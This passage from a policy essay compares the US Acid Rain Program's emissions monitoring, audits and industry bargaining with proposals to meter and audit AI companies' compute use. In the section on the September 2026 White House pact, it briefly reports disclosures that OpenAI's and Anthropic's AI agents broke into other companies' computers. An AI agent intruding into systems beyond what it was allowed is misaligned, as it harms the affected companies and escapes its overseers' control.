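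In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The false reports therefore came more from the arrangement than from a few dishonest firms. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the group got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher pay but no repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take both the fee and a bribe.

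The American testers also worked for the owners of the plants they tested, but apparently did much better. They used calibrated instruments, officials might be watching, and EPA's software compared their results with other data from the plant. Auditors of compute would often have to judge what a job was for, which is closer to the situation in Gujarat, where the auditor's opinion entered the official record with few checks.

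### How a compute report could mislead

A compute report can be wrong in several ways, and the sulfur program had an answer to most of them.

| Problem | Nearest sulfur safeguard | Would it work for compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted work carries a harmless label | None | No |
| The company does research on other firms' machines | Covering nearly every plant from 2000 | Only within one country |
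| Chips are missing from the register | A list of units, checked against electricity output | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Someone changes the log afterwards | Automatic recording, and checks on refiled data | Yes |
| Staff drift into favorable labels without deciding to lie | The bias test | Only if outsiders label the same jobs |

Before 2000, an owner could have run a capped unit less and an uncapped one more, moving the sulfur emissions outside the cap. Congress dealt with this by extending the cap to almost the whole industry. A national compute law can't do the same, because companies can rent chips abroad. Larsen and Dean suggest that each report state that the company did no restricted research on outside machines. Like the signed declaration in the sulfur program, this wouldn't detect hidden work, but a company that left such work out would be making a false statement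 rather than just an omission.

Three plants in the inspector general's sample altered their records, apparently by accident, by changing a monitor's settings on file after EPA had accepted test results calculated with the old ones. The results no longer matched the settings. This affected only eight of 231,132 daily tests, but EPA's software had not detected it, and the agency planned to add a check that would make owners recalculate and refile. A compute regulator could include a similar check from the start, so that any later change to a log entry or to the conversion ratio between chips reopens every report that relied on it. The daily hashes of the log described earlier would reveal changes that the company didn't declare.

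A monitor can pass a test by meeting the main standard or an easier alternative, and owners have to report which one it met. In the same sample, owners mislabeled 5,729 cases, about 2.4 percent of the total, and all but four of these errors made the monitor look better than it was. The errors had no effect on anyone's allowances, so the most likely cause is habit or badly configured software. If labels drift in the owner's favor when nothing depends on them, they will probably drift further when they decide whether a team gets its chips.

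EPA's bias test suits this problem because it doesn't depend on motive. The regulator could treat labels the same way, correcting a company's reported share whenever the blind panel of reviewers described earlier consistently found more capabilities research than the company had reported.

A company can also mislead without saying anything false, by reading an unclear rule in its own favor. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* focuses mainly on such loopholes and calls for accounting standards that leave less room for strategic gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. EPA dealt with unclear rules by letting owners petition for rulings on doubtful cases and by publishing a long manual that gave everyone else a common interpretation. A compute regulator would need such a process from the first week, since companies would have hundreds of doubtful cases.

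### Auditing the purpose of a job

A smokestack has no intentions, so none of the sulfur safeguards helps much when auditors have to judge what a job was for.

Larsen and Dean rely mainly on the published sample of projects, along with the additional measures behind their 6 percent error target. They also warn that a group inside the company might hide its work from the company's leaders. Signed declarations can't address this risk, because the chief executive would sign a false report in good faith.

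The AI Futures Project would rather avoid the question of purpose by making companies publish their safety research. It suggests starting with a requirement that companies use about 5 percent of their compute for this research, low enough that little would be lost if all of it secretly went to improving models. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask an auditor for further deletions, and the auditor would make sure that nothing useful for capabilities stayed secret. If this worked, the requirement could rise to 25 percent.

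A publication requirement might lead researchers to keep the company's best methods out of their experiments, and so study models unlike the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project considers another option competitive, in which auditors would check that the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its own models. This would keep the research realistic but bring back the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

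Employees are probably the best source of evidence about purpose, because a large mislabeled project needs many people who know what it is for. If each of them has a 5 percent chance of telling an interviewer, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 40 people on the project, but only 23 percent with five. (This assumes they decide independently, which colleagues rarely do.) The UN advisers list whistleblower protections as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and protections might be enough to enforce a minimum share for customers if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Interviews would do little about drift, because staff who have come to believe a label would tell interviewers it is accurate.

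Auditors could also read what researchers write to each other. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes giving inspectors from the United States and China physical access to leading AI companies, plus read-only access to their communications, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would see about as much as a company's head of security. This might well expose a project that was logged as safety research but that its own team described differently. It would also show each government the other side's most valuable research, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that unless it was very frightened.

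Surprise checks would be easier for AI inspectors than for EPA's. A power plant unit may be switched off when an EPA inspector arrives, but a large AI company's chips run day and night, and an auditor with read-only access can check any hour of the log without traveling or giving notice.

### Who could audit AI companies

As of December 2026, there is no accredited profession of compute auditors. Lifland wants third-party auditors, ideally with government support. The AI Futures Project would accept either private or government auditors, with access like a trusted employee's. The possible auditors differ in what they know and whom they depend on.

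The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic are the furthest along, since the company plans to have them monitor its compute allocation. They understand AI research well enough to question a label. But Anthropic invited them and can withdraw the invitation, which gives it some of the power that plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

Professional services firms have the staff and experience to audit large companies. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by one such firm, Alvarez & Marsal, proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of the rules for deploying American AI abroad. The firm helped design and build a compliance system behind the computing framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and asks readers to weigh its analysis with that interest in mind. The paper leaves open how to accredit auditors, control conflicts of interest, respond if a few firms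 dominate the market, and assign liability for bad audits, although details like these determined whether audits in Gujarat were real or fictitious.

Government inspectors would not depend on the companies for their income, but they would need skills that AI companies pay far more for. Governments can also misuse audits. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute share applies equally to every company, which makes it hard to use against a company the government dislikes. That protection weakens if an official decides which projects count as capabilities research.

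A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat design whichever group did the work. Every covered company would pay into a fund, and the regulator would set the fee, assign the auditors and rotate them. A second team would repeat part of each audit, which could be a small part if the first team is badly compromised. If an auditor wrongly approved 29 percent of a company's labels, as auditors in Gujarat did with pollution readings, rechecking 20 random entries would almost certainly find at least one error. If the auditor wrongly approved 5 percent, the chance would be 64 percent.

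Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare two measurements of the same chimney, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an AI experiment was safety research. An auditor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second reviewer would learn to guess that reviewer's answer. Bonuses would be safer for parts of the audit with a right answer, such as counting chips and matching chip-hours to invoices.

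The small number of leading AI companies makes auditing harder in some ways and easier in others. With half a dozen clients and perhaps three qualified auditors, random assignment would be predictable, and an auditor who lost one client would lose a large part of its business. The second team would also give more outsiders access to a company's secrets. Schakenbach and colleagues suggest making any third party that submits data legally accountable along with the plant's owner, which would give auditors a legal risk to weigh against losing a client. Having few companies would make close oversight easier, since a compute regulator could keep a team inside every large AI company all year, while EPA had more than 1,000 plants to cover and reached about six a year.

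## Cost and industry resistance

Monitoring was a small part of what power companies spent on the sulfur dioxide program, and many could recover the money from their customers. They still argued over the details for years, even though Congress had given them free allowances worth far more than the monitors cost. Compute meters would probably also be cheap compared with the chips they measured. But AI companies have more to lose from outside measurement, and governments have not yet offered them much in return.

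### What the stack monitors cost

Resources gives an average monitoring cost of about $124,000 per unit a year in the program's early years, including equipment and operation. In 1995 owners spent $48 million to $54 million on monitoring, or 7 percent of their compliance costs. At that average, this spending would cover roughly 390 to 435 units, more than the 263 Congress listed, because some owners brought other units into the first phase early.

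Swift (2001), in *Command Without Control*, cites a much higher figure of almost $1 million per stack. Critics of monitoring could use it, though Swift, a lawyer at the Environmental Law Institute, was arguing for more cap-and-trade programs. Swift doesn't say what period the figure covers. It seems too high for a purchase price, since four manufacturers had quoted $200,000 to $300,000 for a steam plant's monitors, plus about $30,000 a year to run them, according to the transcript of a public hearing, EPA's *Acid Rain Proposals Public Hearing Chicago Ill* (1992). It fits the cost over a monitor's lifetime better. At 7 percent interest, the rate EPA uses for this equipment, paying $124,000 a year for 12 years is equivalent to paying about $985,000 at the start. If that is the explanation, Swift's $1 million and the $124,000 a year are the same expense.

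EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (2025), the latest federal estimate, puts owners' costs at about $286 million a year, with $163 million for 1.76 million hours of work and $123 million for equipment, testing contractors and supplies. This is more than five times the 1995 total, mainly because the program now covers about eight times as many units.

The cost of monitoring a unit depends on what its owner has to measure. The table adds up EPA's estimates for equipment, testing, maintenance and quarterly reports, but leaves out some smaller items, such as smoke opacity monitors.

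| Kind of unit | Number of units | Cost per unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide, flow and other gases measured in the stack | 460 | $123,000 |
| Sulfur dioxide calculated from fuel, nitrogen oxides measured in the stack | 2,324 | $85,000 |
| Both calculated | 293 | $20,000 |
| Low emitters using default rates | 150 | $4,000 |

A full set of stack monitors costs almost exactly what it did in the 1990s, while prices in general have roughly doubled. The real cost has probably fallen by about half, if the 1990s and current estimates cover the same items.

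The 460 fully monitored units account for only a fifth of the total. About 70 percent comes from the oil and gas units in the second row, which emit very little sulfur. Similarly, metering thousands of small computing sites might cost more than metering the few large ones that do most of the computing.

EPA and the state agencies spend about $4 million a year on the program, or roughly $1 for every $70 that owners spend. EPA keeps its costs low because owners measure their own emissions, and software checks the reports.

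### Who paid for them

In the early 1990s most American utilities had a monopoly in their area, and state commissions set their rates to cover approved costs plus a profit, so a utility could usually add the cost of its monitors to customers' bills. The amounts were too small for most customers to notice. Fossil-fuel plants in the United States generate about 2.5 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so EPA's $286 million comes to about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A home that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours from these plants would pay a little over $1 a year.

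The program was harder on some owners than others. Chan and colleagues report that utilities in some states were unsure whether their commissions would let them recover the cost of buying allowances. In states with competitive electricity markets, coal plants rarely set the price, so their owners had to absorb more of the cost. Very small utilities bore the heaviest burden. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1995) cites an earlier analysis in which the whole program, including monitoring, could in the worst case cost a small utility 6 to 7 percent of the value of its electricity. About a third of the 105 small utilities then affected could face costs that high.

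No commission guarantees that AI companies will recover their costs. They would have to raise prices or accept lower profits, while competing with any foreign company that had no meters to pay for.

### What the utilities objected to

EPA proposed its monitoring rule in December 1991 and held three public hearings on it. At the last one, in Chicago in January 1992, large utilities mostly accepted that coal units would have monitors, since Congress had already required them. They objected to the details of the rule, many of which were expensive.

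EPA's most expensive proposal was to have owners sample the coal going into each unit every six hours, so that they could estimate emissions whenever a monitor failed. Union Electric, a Missouri company with 12 coal units that would need the sampling, said it would cost tens of millions of dollars. A coalition of about 30 utilities estimated that the equipment would cost $500,000 to $1 million per plant and pointed out that a second monitor would be much cheaper.

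Small owners complained about paying for monitors on machines that hardly ever ran. The American Hospital Association noted that the proposal covered new generators of every size, including those hospitals keep for power cuts. A 250-bed hospital in Lowell, Massachusetts, had burned 250 gallons of diesel in its generators in all of 1991. An association of Iowa's town-owned utilities, most of which had fewer than 1,000 customers, said that monitoring a new small diesel generator would cost about as much each year as the generator earned.

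The utilities also disliked the bias test, which raises low readings but never reduces high ones. Missouri's utility regulator agreed with them. It reported that 40 percent of recent sulfur dioxide tests at the state's plants would have failed, and that the bias test could cost one utility more than $5 million a year. The regulator expected customers to pay that cost eventually.

EPA gave way on some of these points.

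| Objection in 1992 | Result |
|---|---|
| Coal sampling every six hours to fill gaps | Part 75 fills most gaps from the monitor's own earlier readings |
| Monitors on hospitals' emergency generators | EPA exempted new units of 25 megawatts or less that burn low-sulfur fuel |
| A combined accuracy limit for sulfur dioxide and flow | Part 75 has no combined limit |
| Only 30 days after the end of the year to finish buying allowances | By 2004 owners had until March 1 |
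| A bias test that works in one direction | EPA kept it |

EPA mostly dropped requirements that added cost but did little to improve accuracy. It kept the bias test, which removed an owner's main incentive to let a monitor read low. A compute regulator will get a similar mix of complaints, and could judge each one by whether the requested change would let a company report less compute than it used.

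Environmental advocates, on the other side, insisted on continuous monitors in 1990, according to *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (Stavins, 2005). Critics of emissions markets called the permits "licenses to pollute", and a continuous record was the best evidence that a plant had paid for everything it emitted. Requiring monitors therefore helped persuade environmental groups to accept trading. No group with comparable influence has yet demanded compute meters in exchange for accepting something the AI industry wants.

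### The lawsuits and the 1995 revisions

EPA issued the final rule in January 1993, and several parties challenged parts of it in a federal appeals court that March. The lead case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Browner*, is named for an environmental group, so not all of the challengers came from industry. EPA and the parties signed a settlement on the monitoring issues on April 17, 1995, more than three months after the cap began.

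A month later EPA published two sets of changes. It issued those it expected nobody to oppose as a direct final rule. A companion document, EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1995), was an interim rule on other issues, open to comment. The direct final rule clarified testing deadlines, simplified the alternatives to stack monitors for oil and gas units, and cut monitoring costs by 10 to 40 percent for small units that run only when demand is high. EPA described the changes as technical, with no major shift in policy. Further revisions followed in November 1996 and 1999.

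The monitoring lawsuits did not delay the program. By the time of the settlement, owners of first-phase units had already tested their monitors and sent in their first quarterly reports. A lawsuit over nitrogen oxides did cause a delay. Congress had told EPA to set limits based on what plants could achieve with "low NOx burner technology", and Swift writes that a court fight over the meaning of that phrase delayed the limits by a year. That dispute held up the limits because it was about what the law covered. The monitoring disputes were about how to measure something that everyone could identify, so the old rule could stay in force while lawyers negotiated.

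The first company to challenge a ceiling on capabilities research would probably attack the definition of that research. A regulator could put the list of chips and the job log in a separate rule, so that a court could suspend the definition without stopping the record-keeping.

### Why the utilities went along

Congress's most valuable offer was free allowances. Chan and colleagues call them critical for winning the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the power companies that expected to lose most, those in the Midwest that burned high-sulfur coal. Members of Congress fought hard for extra allowances for plants in their own districts, so the allocation also won votes.

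The basic first-phase allocation was about 5.7 million allowances a year. At $131 each, the price in EPA's first auction in March 1993, they were worth about $750 million, roughly 15 times the yearly cost of first-phase monitoring. In mid-1991, when the industry was deciding how hard to resist, utilities expected first-phase prices of at least $300, which would have made the allowances worth at least $1.7 billion a year.

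Owners could also choose how they cut emissions. For a cut of ten million tons, Swift compares an estimate of about $7 billion a year for requiring scrubbers with one of about $1.2 billion for a cap with trading. EPA could allow this choice only because it could check the results with the monitors. A utility that disliked the monitors had to consider that a law without them would be much more expensive.

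Owners had less freedom in how they monitored emissions. *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*, from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, predicted that the monitors would be costly, partly because owners had few other options. Burtraw (1996), of the think tank Resources for the Future, supported the program but wanted more flexibility to test other monitoring methods.

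Consultation also helped. Before proposing the rules, EPA set up an Acid Rain Advisory Committee with members from industry, the states and environmental groups, which met five times in 1991 for two or three days each time. The economist Paul Joskow was a member, as he and Schmalensee disclose in an article on the program. Another member, Bob Bergstrom, a lawyer for an Iowa utility, told the Chicago hearing that without the committee the industry would have been in total confusion. He used the rest of his time to praise some parts of the proposal and introduce a colleague who criticized others. The process is worth copying because it produced an opponent who also supported parts of the proposal.

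The industry also put its own money into making the monitors work. Its research institute, EPRI, started a monitoring program two years after Congress passed the law, according to EPRI Journal's *Three decades of emissions monitoring research help industry navigate new challenges*.

Some opinions changed as people got used to the system. In May 2011, Harvard held a workshop for economists, lawyers, former officials and leaders of nongovernmental organizations who knew the program well. Chan and colleagues report that one participant initially opposed the requirement for costly real-time monitors but later saw it as central to the program's legitimacy. The workshop's rules kept the participant anonymous, and people who attend a meeting about a successful program are not a random sample. But industry also seems to have accepted the system. When EPA invited comments on the cost of its reporting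 requirements in September 2024, it received none.

### What a compute meter might cost

The federal government once came close to requiring compute reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of about 5,000 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $500,000 a year. Power plant owners spend about 350 times as many hours a year on the Acid Rain Program.

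The proposal was cheap because companies would describe their own activities, and no one would independently measure their compute. The department took comments until October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

A system that could enforce a limit would cost more. A company with a million H100-equivalents, for example, would pay $17.5 billion a year to rent them at $2 per chip-hour, or $30 billion to buy them at $30,000 each. The equipment rows below use Cankaya's targets for traffic recorders, spread over five years. All other figures are assumptions.

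| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year | Share of $17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly reports | 1,000 staff hours each, at $200 an hour | $5 million | 0.03 percent |
| Auditors inside the company | 30 people at $500,000 each | $15 million | 0.09 percent |
| Traffic recorders, ideal cost | 1 percent of the price of the chips | $60 million | 0.3 percent |
| Traffic recorders, highest acceptable cost | 10 percent of the price of the chips | $600 million | 3.4 percent |
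| Meters built into chips | Chips run 1 percent slower | $175 million | 1 percent |

Reports and auditors would cost almost nothing at this scale, even if the estimates are several times too low. Equipment would be a significant expense. At the top of the range, this one company would spend twice as much as the whole American power industry spends on the Acid Rain Program. The last row is the most uncertain because the slowdown is unknown.

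Metering a domestic limit with logs, bills and auditors is therefore cheap enough that cost is a weak argument against it. A treaty that required recorders on every link would need a stronger justification for its cost. In either system, the limit would cost a company far more than the metering, because it would restrict how the company could use chips it had already bought.

### Leaked secrets

Power companies lost little when EPA published their emissions, but a compute regulator would hold records that competitors and foreign governments would pay a great deal for. A rival that read a company's log of research jobs would learn which ideas the company had tried, which it had dropped, and where it was suddenly using ten times as much compute. That could save the rival months of work, even without the company's models or code.

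One agency holding the logs of every leading company would be a more attractive target for hackers than any single company, and the government's security record is not reassuring. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email account of the commerce secretary, whose department would have received the company reports it proposed requiring in 2024.

The best answer is the division of records described earlier, which leaves the logs on the company's premises. This removes the single target, but auditors would still pose a risk because they might move between clients or go to work for one of them. A regulator could make auditors wait a long time before taking such jobs, but would have to pay them enough to accept the restriction.

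### New security holes in chips

Chip makers have objected most strongly to functions that track or control chips after the sale. The best-known bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they could be exported, and would make exporters report diverted chips. It would not require chips to count their operations.

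That August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a company blog post against building "kill switches" or back doors into chips. He said that any hidden way in for a government is also a way in for criminals and hostile states, and that hardware flaws are much harder to repair than software flaws. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but let American officials recover the key. In 1994 a researcher found a way to defeat the government access feature, and few people bought the chip.

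The argument is strong for compute meters, because the same few designs are used in hospitals, banks and armies all over the world. An intruder who took over a stack monitor could falsify one plant's emissions records, but one who obtained the master key for a chip maker's secure meters might be able to falsify the records of millions of chips and, if the meters could also stop the chips, shut them down.

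Customers may also refuse to buy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, had back doors. American legislators were still only discussing tracking functions. Any Chinese buyer with a choice would have had another reason to prefer Huawei.

These objections apply much more to switches than to counters. An intruder could not stop a hospital's computers through a meter that can only sign and report a total, though the meter could still leak information or report false totals. Legislators could therefore require counting and leave enforcement to fines and courts, as Congress did for sulfur. They would then give up enforcement by the chip itself, which is the appeal of Petrie's design. Nvidia plans to require foreign cloud companies to run its location tool, which suggests that it can accept some tracking, but that tool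 is software that Nvidia controls.

### State surveillance

A government that can see every job on every large cluster can learn a great deal about the people who use those clusters. Customers discuss medical questions, legal problems and political opinions with chatbots. A log kept to prove that an hour of compute went to customers has to identify those customers in some way. Officials who only wanted to enforce a limit on research could end up with a list of who had asked what, and later officials might use it for other purposes.

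Supporters of metering usually reply that the system would collect only what the limit needs. The sulfur program weakens that reply because it also required plants to report carbon dioxide, which Congress had no plan to limit, and ten states later used the same monitoring rules to cap it. Environmentalists rightly count this as a success because the data were about emissions, but civil liberties groups would have called it a clear case of surveillance spreading beyond its original purpose if the data had been about people.

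The danger is worse outside democracies. If every advanced chip had a standard meter, every government that bought the chips would have access to it, including those that would use it to find dissidents' computers.

Technical design can address some privacy concerns. An auditor can check customers' total chip-hours against invoices without reading any conversations, and the register can leave out individual users. These technical limits are easier to defend if the law also forbids police and intelligence agencies to use the records for anything else. A later legislature could repeal that protection, so it is safer never to collect the conversations.

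### An advantage for large companies

The costs in the table hardly matter to a company with a million chips. A company with 10,000 would pay about $175 million a year to rent them, and the same 30 auditors would cost almost 9 percent of that amount. Larger companies would also have lawyers to argue over the definitions and staff to sit on the advisory committee. Some of them might come to favor a rule that kept smaller competitors out.

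EPA's default rates for small units would fit compute poorly, for the reasons given earlier, but a regulator could still require less work from smaller companies. A small company could submit a list of its chips and its cloud bills, and an auditor could visit for a week each year. The shared fund for auditors could charge each company in proportion to its chips. At $15 per H100-equivalent a year, the company with a million would pay the $15 million in the table, and the one with 10,000 would pay $150,000.

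### The White House pact of September 2026

So far the US government has chosen voluntary promises. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) describes the agreement President Trump announced with technology executives on September 29. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and said they would try to ensure that their tools do not hack into other systems. The agreement was a response to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

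Independent auditors are a step toward enforcing a compute limit, since companies that let outsiders examine their models may find it easier to let them examine their logs. But the commitments The Straits Times describes concern how AI systems behave. None limits compute or requires a company to report it, and a company that drops out faces no fine.

Owners of plants outside the cap, such as factories, could also opt in to the sulfur program and receive allowances. When EPA made its 2025 estimate, it had not received an application in more than ten years. The cost of monitoring is probably one reason, since few companies will install an expensive meter voluntarily.

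The politics of 2026 are also less favorable than those of 1990. President Bush's administration proposed the sulfur cap, and Bush picked the deepest of the three cuts his advisers offered. Trump, by contrast, used the announcement of the pact to support a rapid expansion of data centers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. However, a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

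### What AI companies could get instead of allowances

Free allowances cost the Treasury nothing directly, and only the government could create them. Governments also control several things that AI companies want and that might serve the same purpose.

The most obvious incentive is permission to build. Data centers face local opposition over electricity demand and utility bills, and companies are in a hurry. For a company with a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents waiting for approval, opening 30 days sooner would be worth about $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, while recorders at 1 percent of the price of the chips would cost $30 million. A government could offer faster federal permits to sites that install meters during construction, which is also the cheapest time to install them. But the federal government can't guarantee local approval, and speeding up construction conflicts with a policy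 meant to slow AI down, so the offer would make sense only if the meters came with a limit.

Congress could also offer companies one federal rule in place of many state ones if they accept meters. The draft bills described earlier would already override or suspend state AI laws. If Congress gives companies that protection without asking for meters, it will lose one of its best ways to get them to agree.

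Freedom from detailed supervision would be a closer parallel to the sulfur bargain. A company that stayed under a metered ceiling could release its products without official approval of each model. This offer is the most likely to appeal to engineers but the hardest to make safely, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The government would still need tests of the most capable models, so the companies would get less freedom than the utilities did.

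Under Christoph's tradable permits, the government could copy the sulfur dioxide program directly by handing out the first permits free. Allocating them by recent compute use would reward companies for rushing to acquire chips. Equal shares would avoid the rush but would give the leading companies the least reason to agree.

None of these offers would fully compensate a company for losing its lead. An AI company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a utility that cut its emissions kept its customers because they had nowhere else to buy electricity. Companies that already say they would go slower if their rivals did, such as Anthropic, may value reliable metering of those rivals more than any subsidy, but only if it covers the rivals they fear most, some of which are in China.
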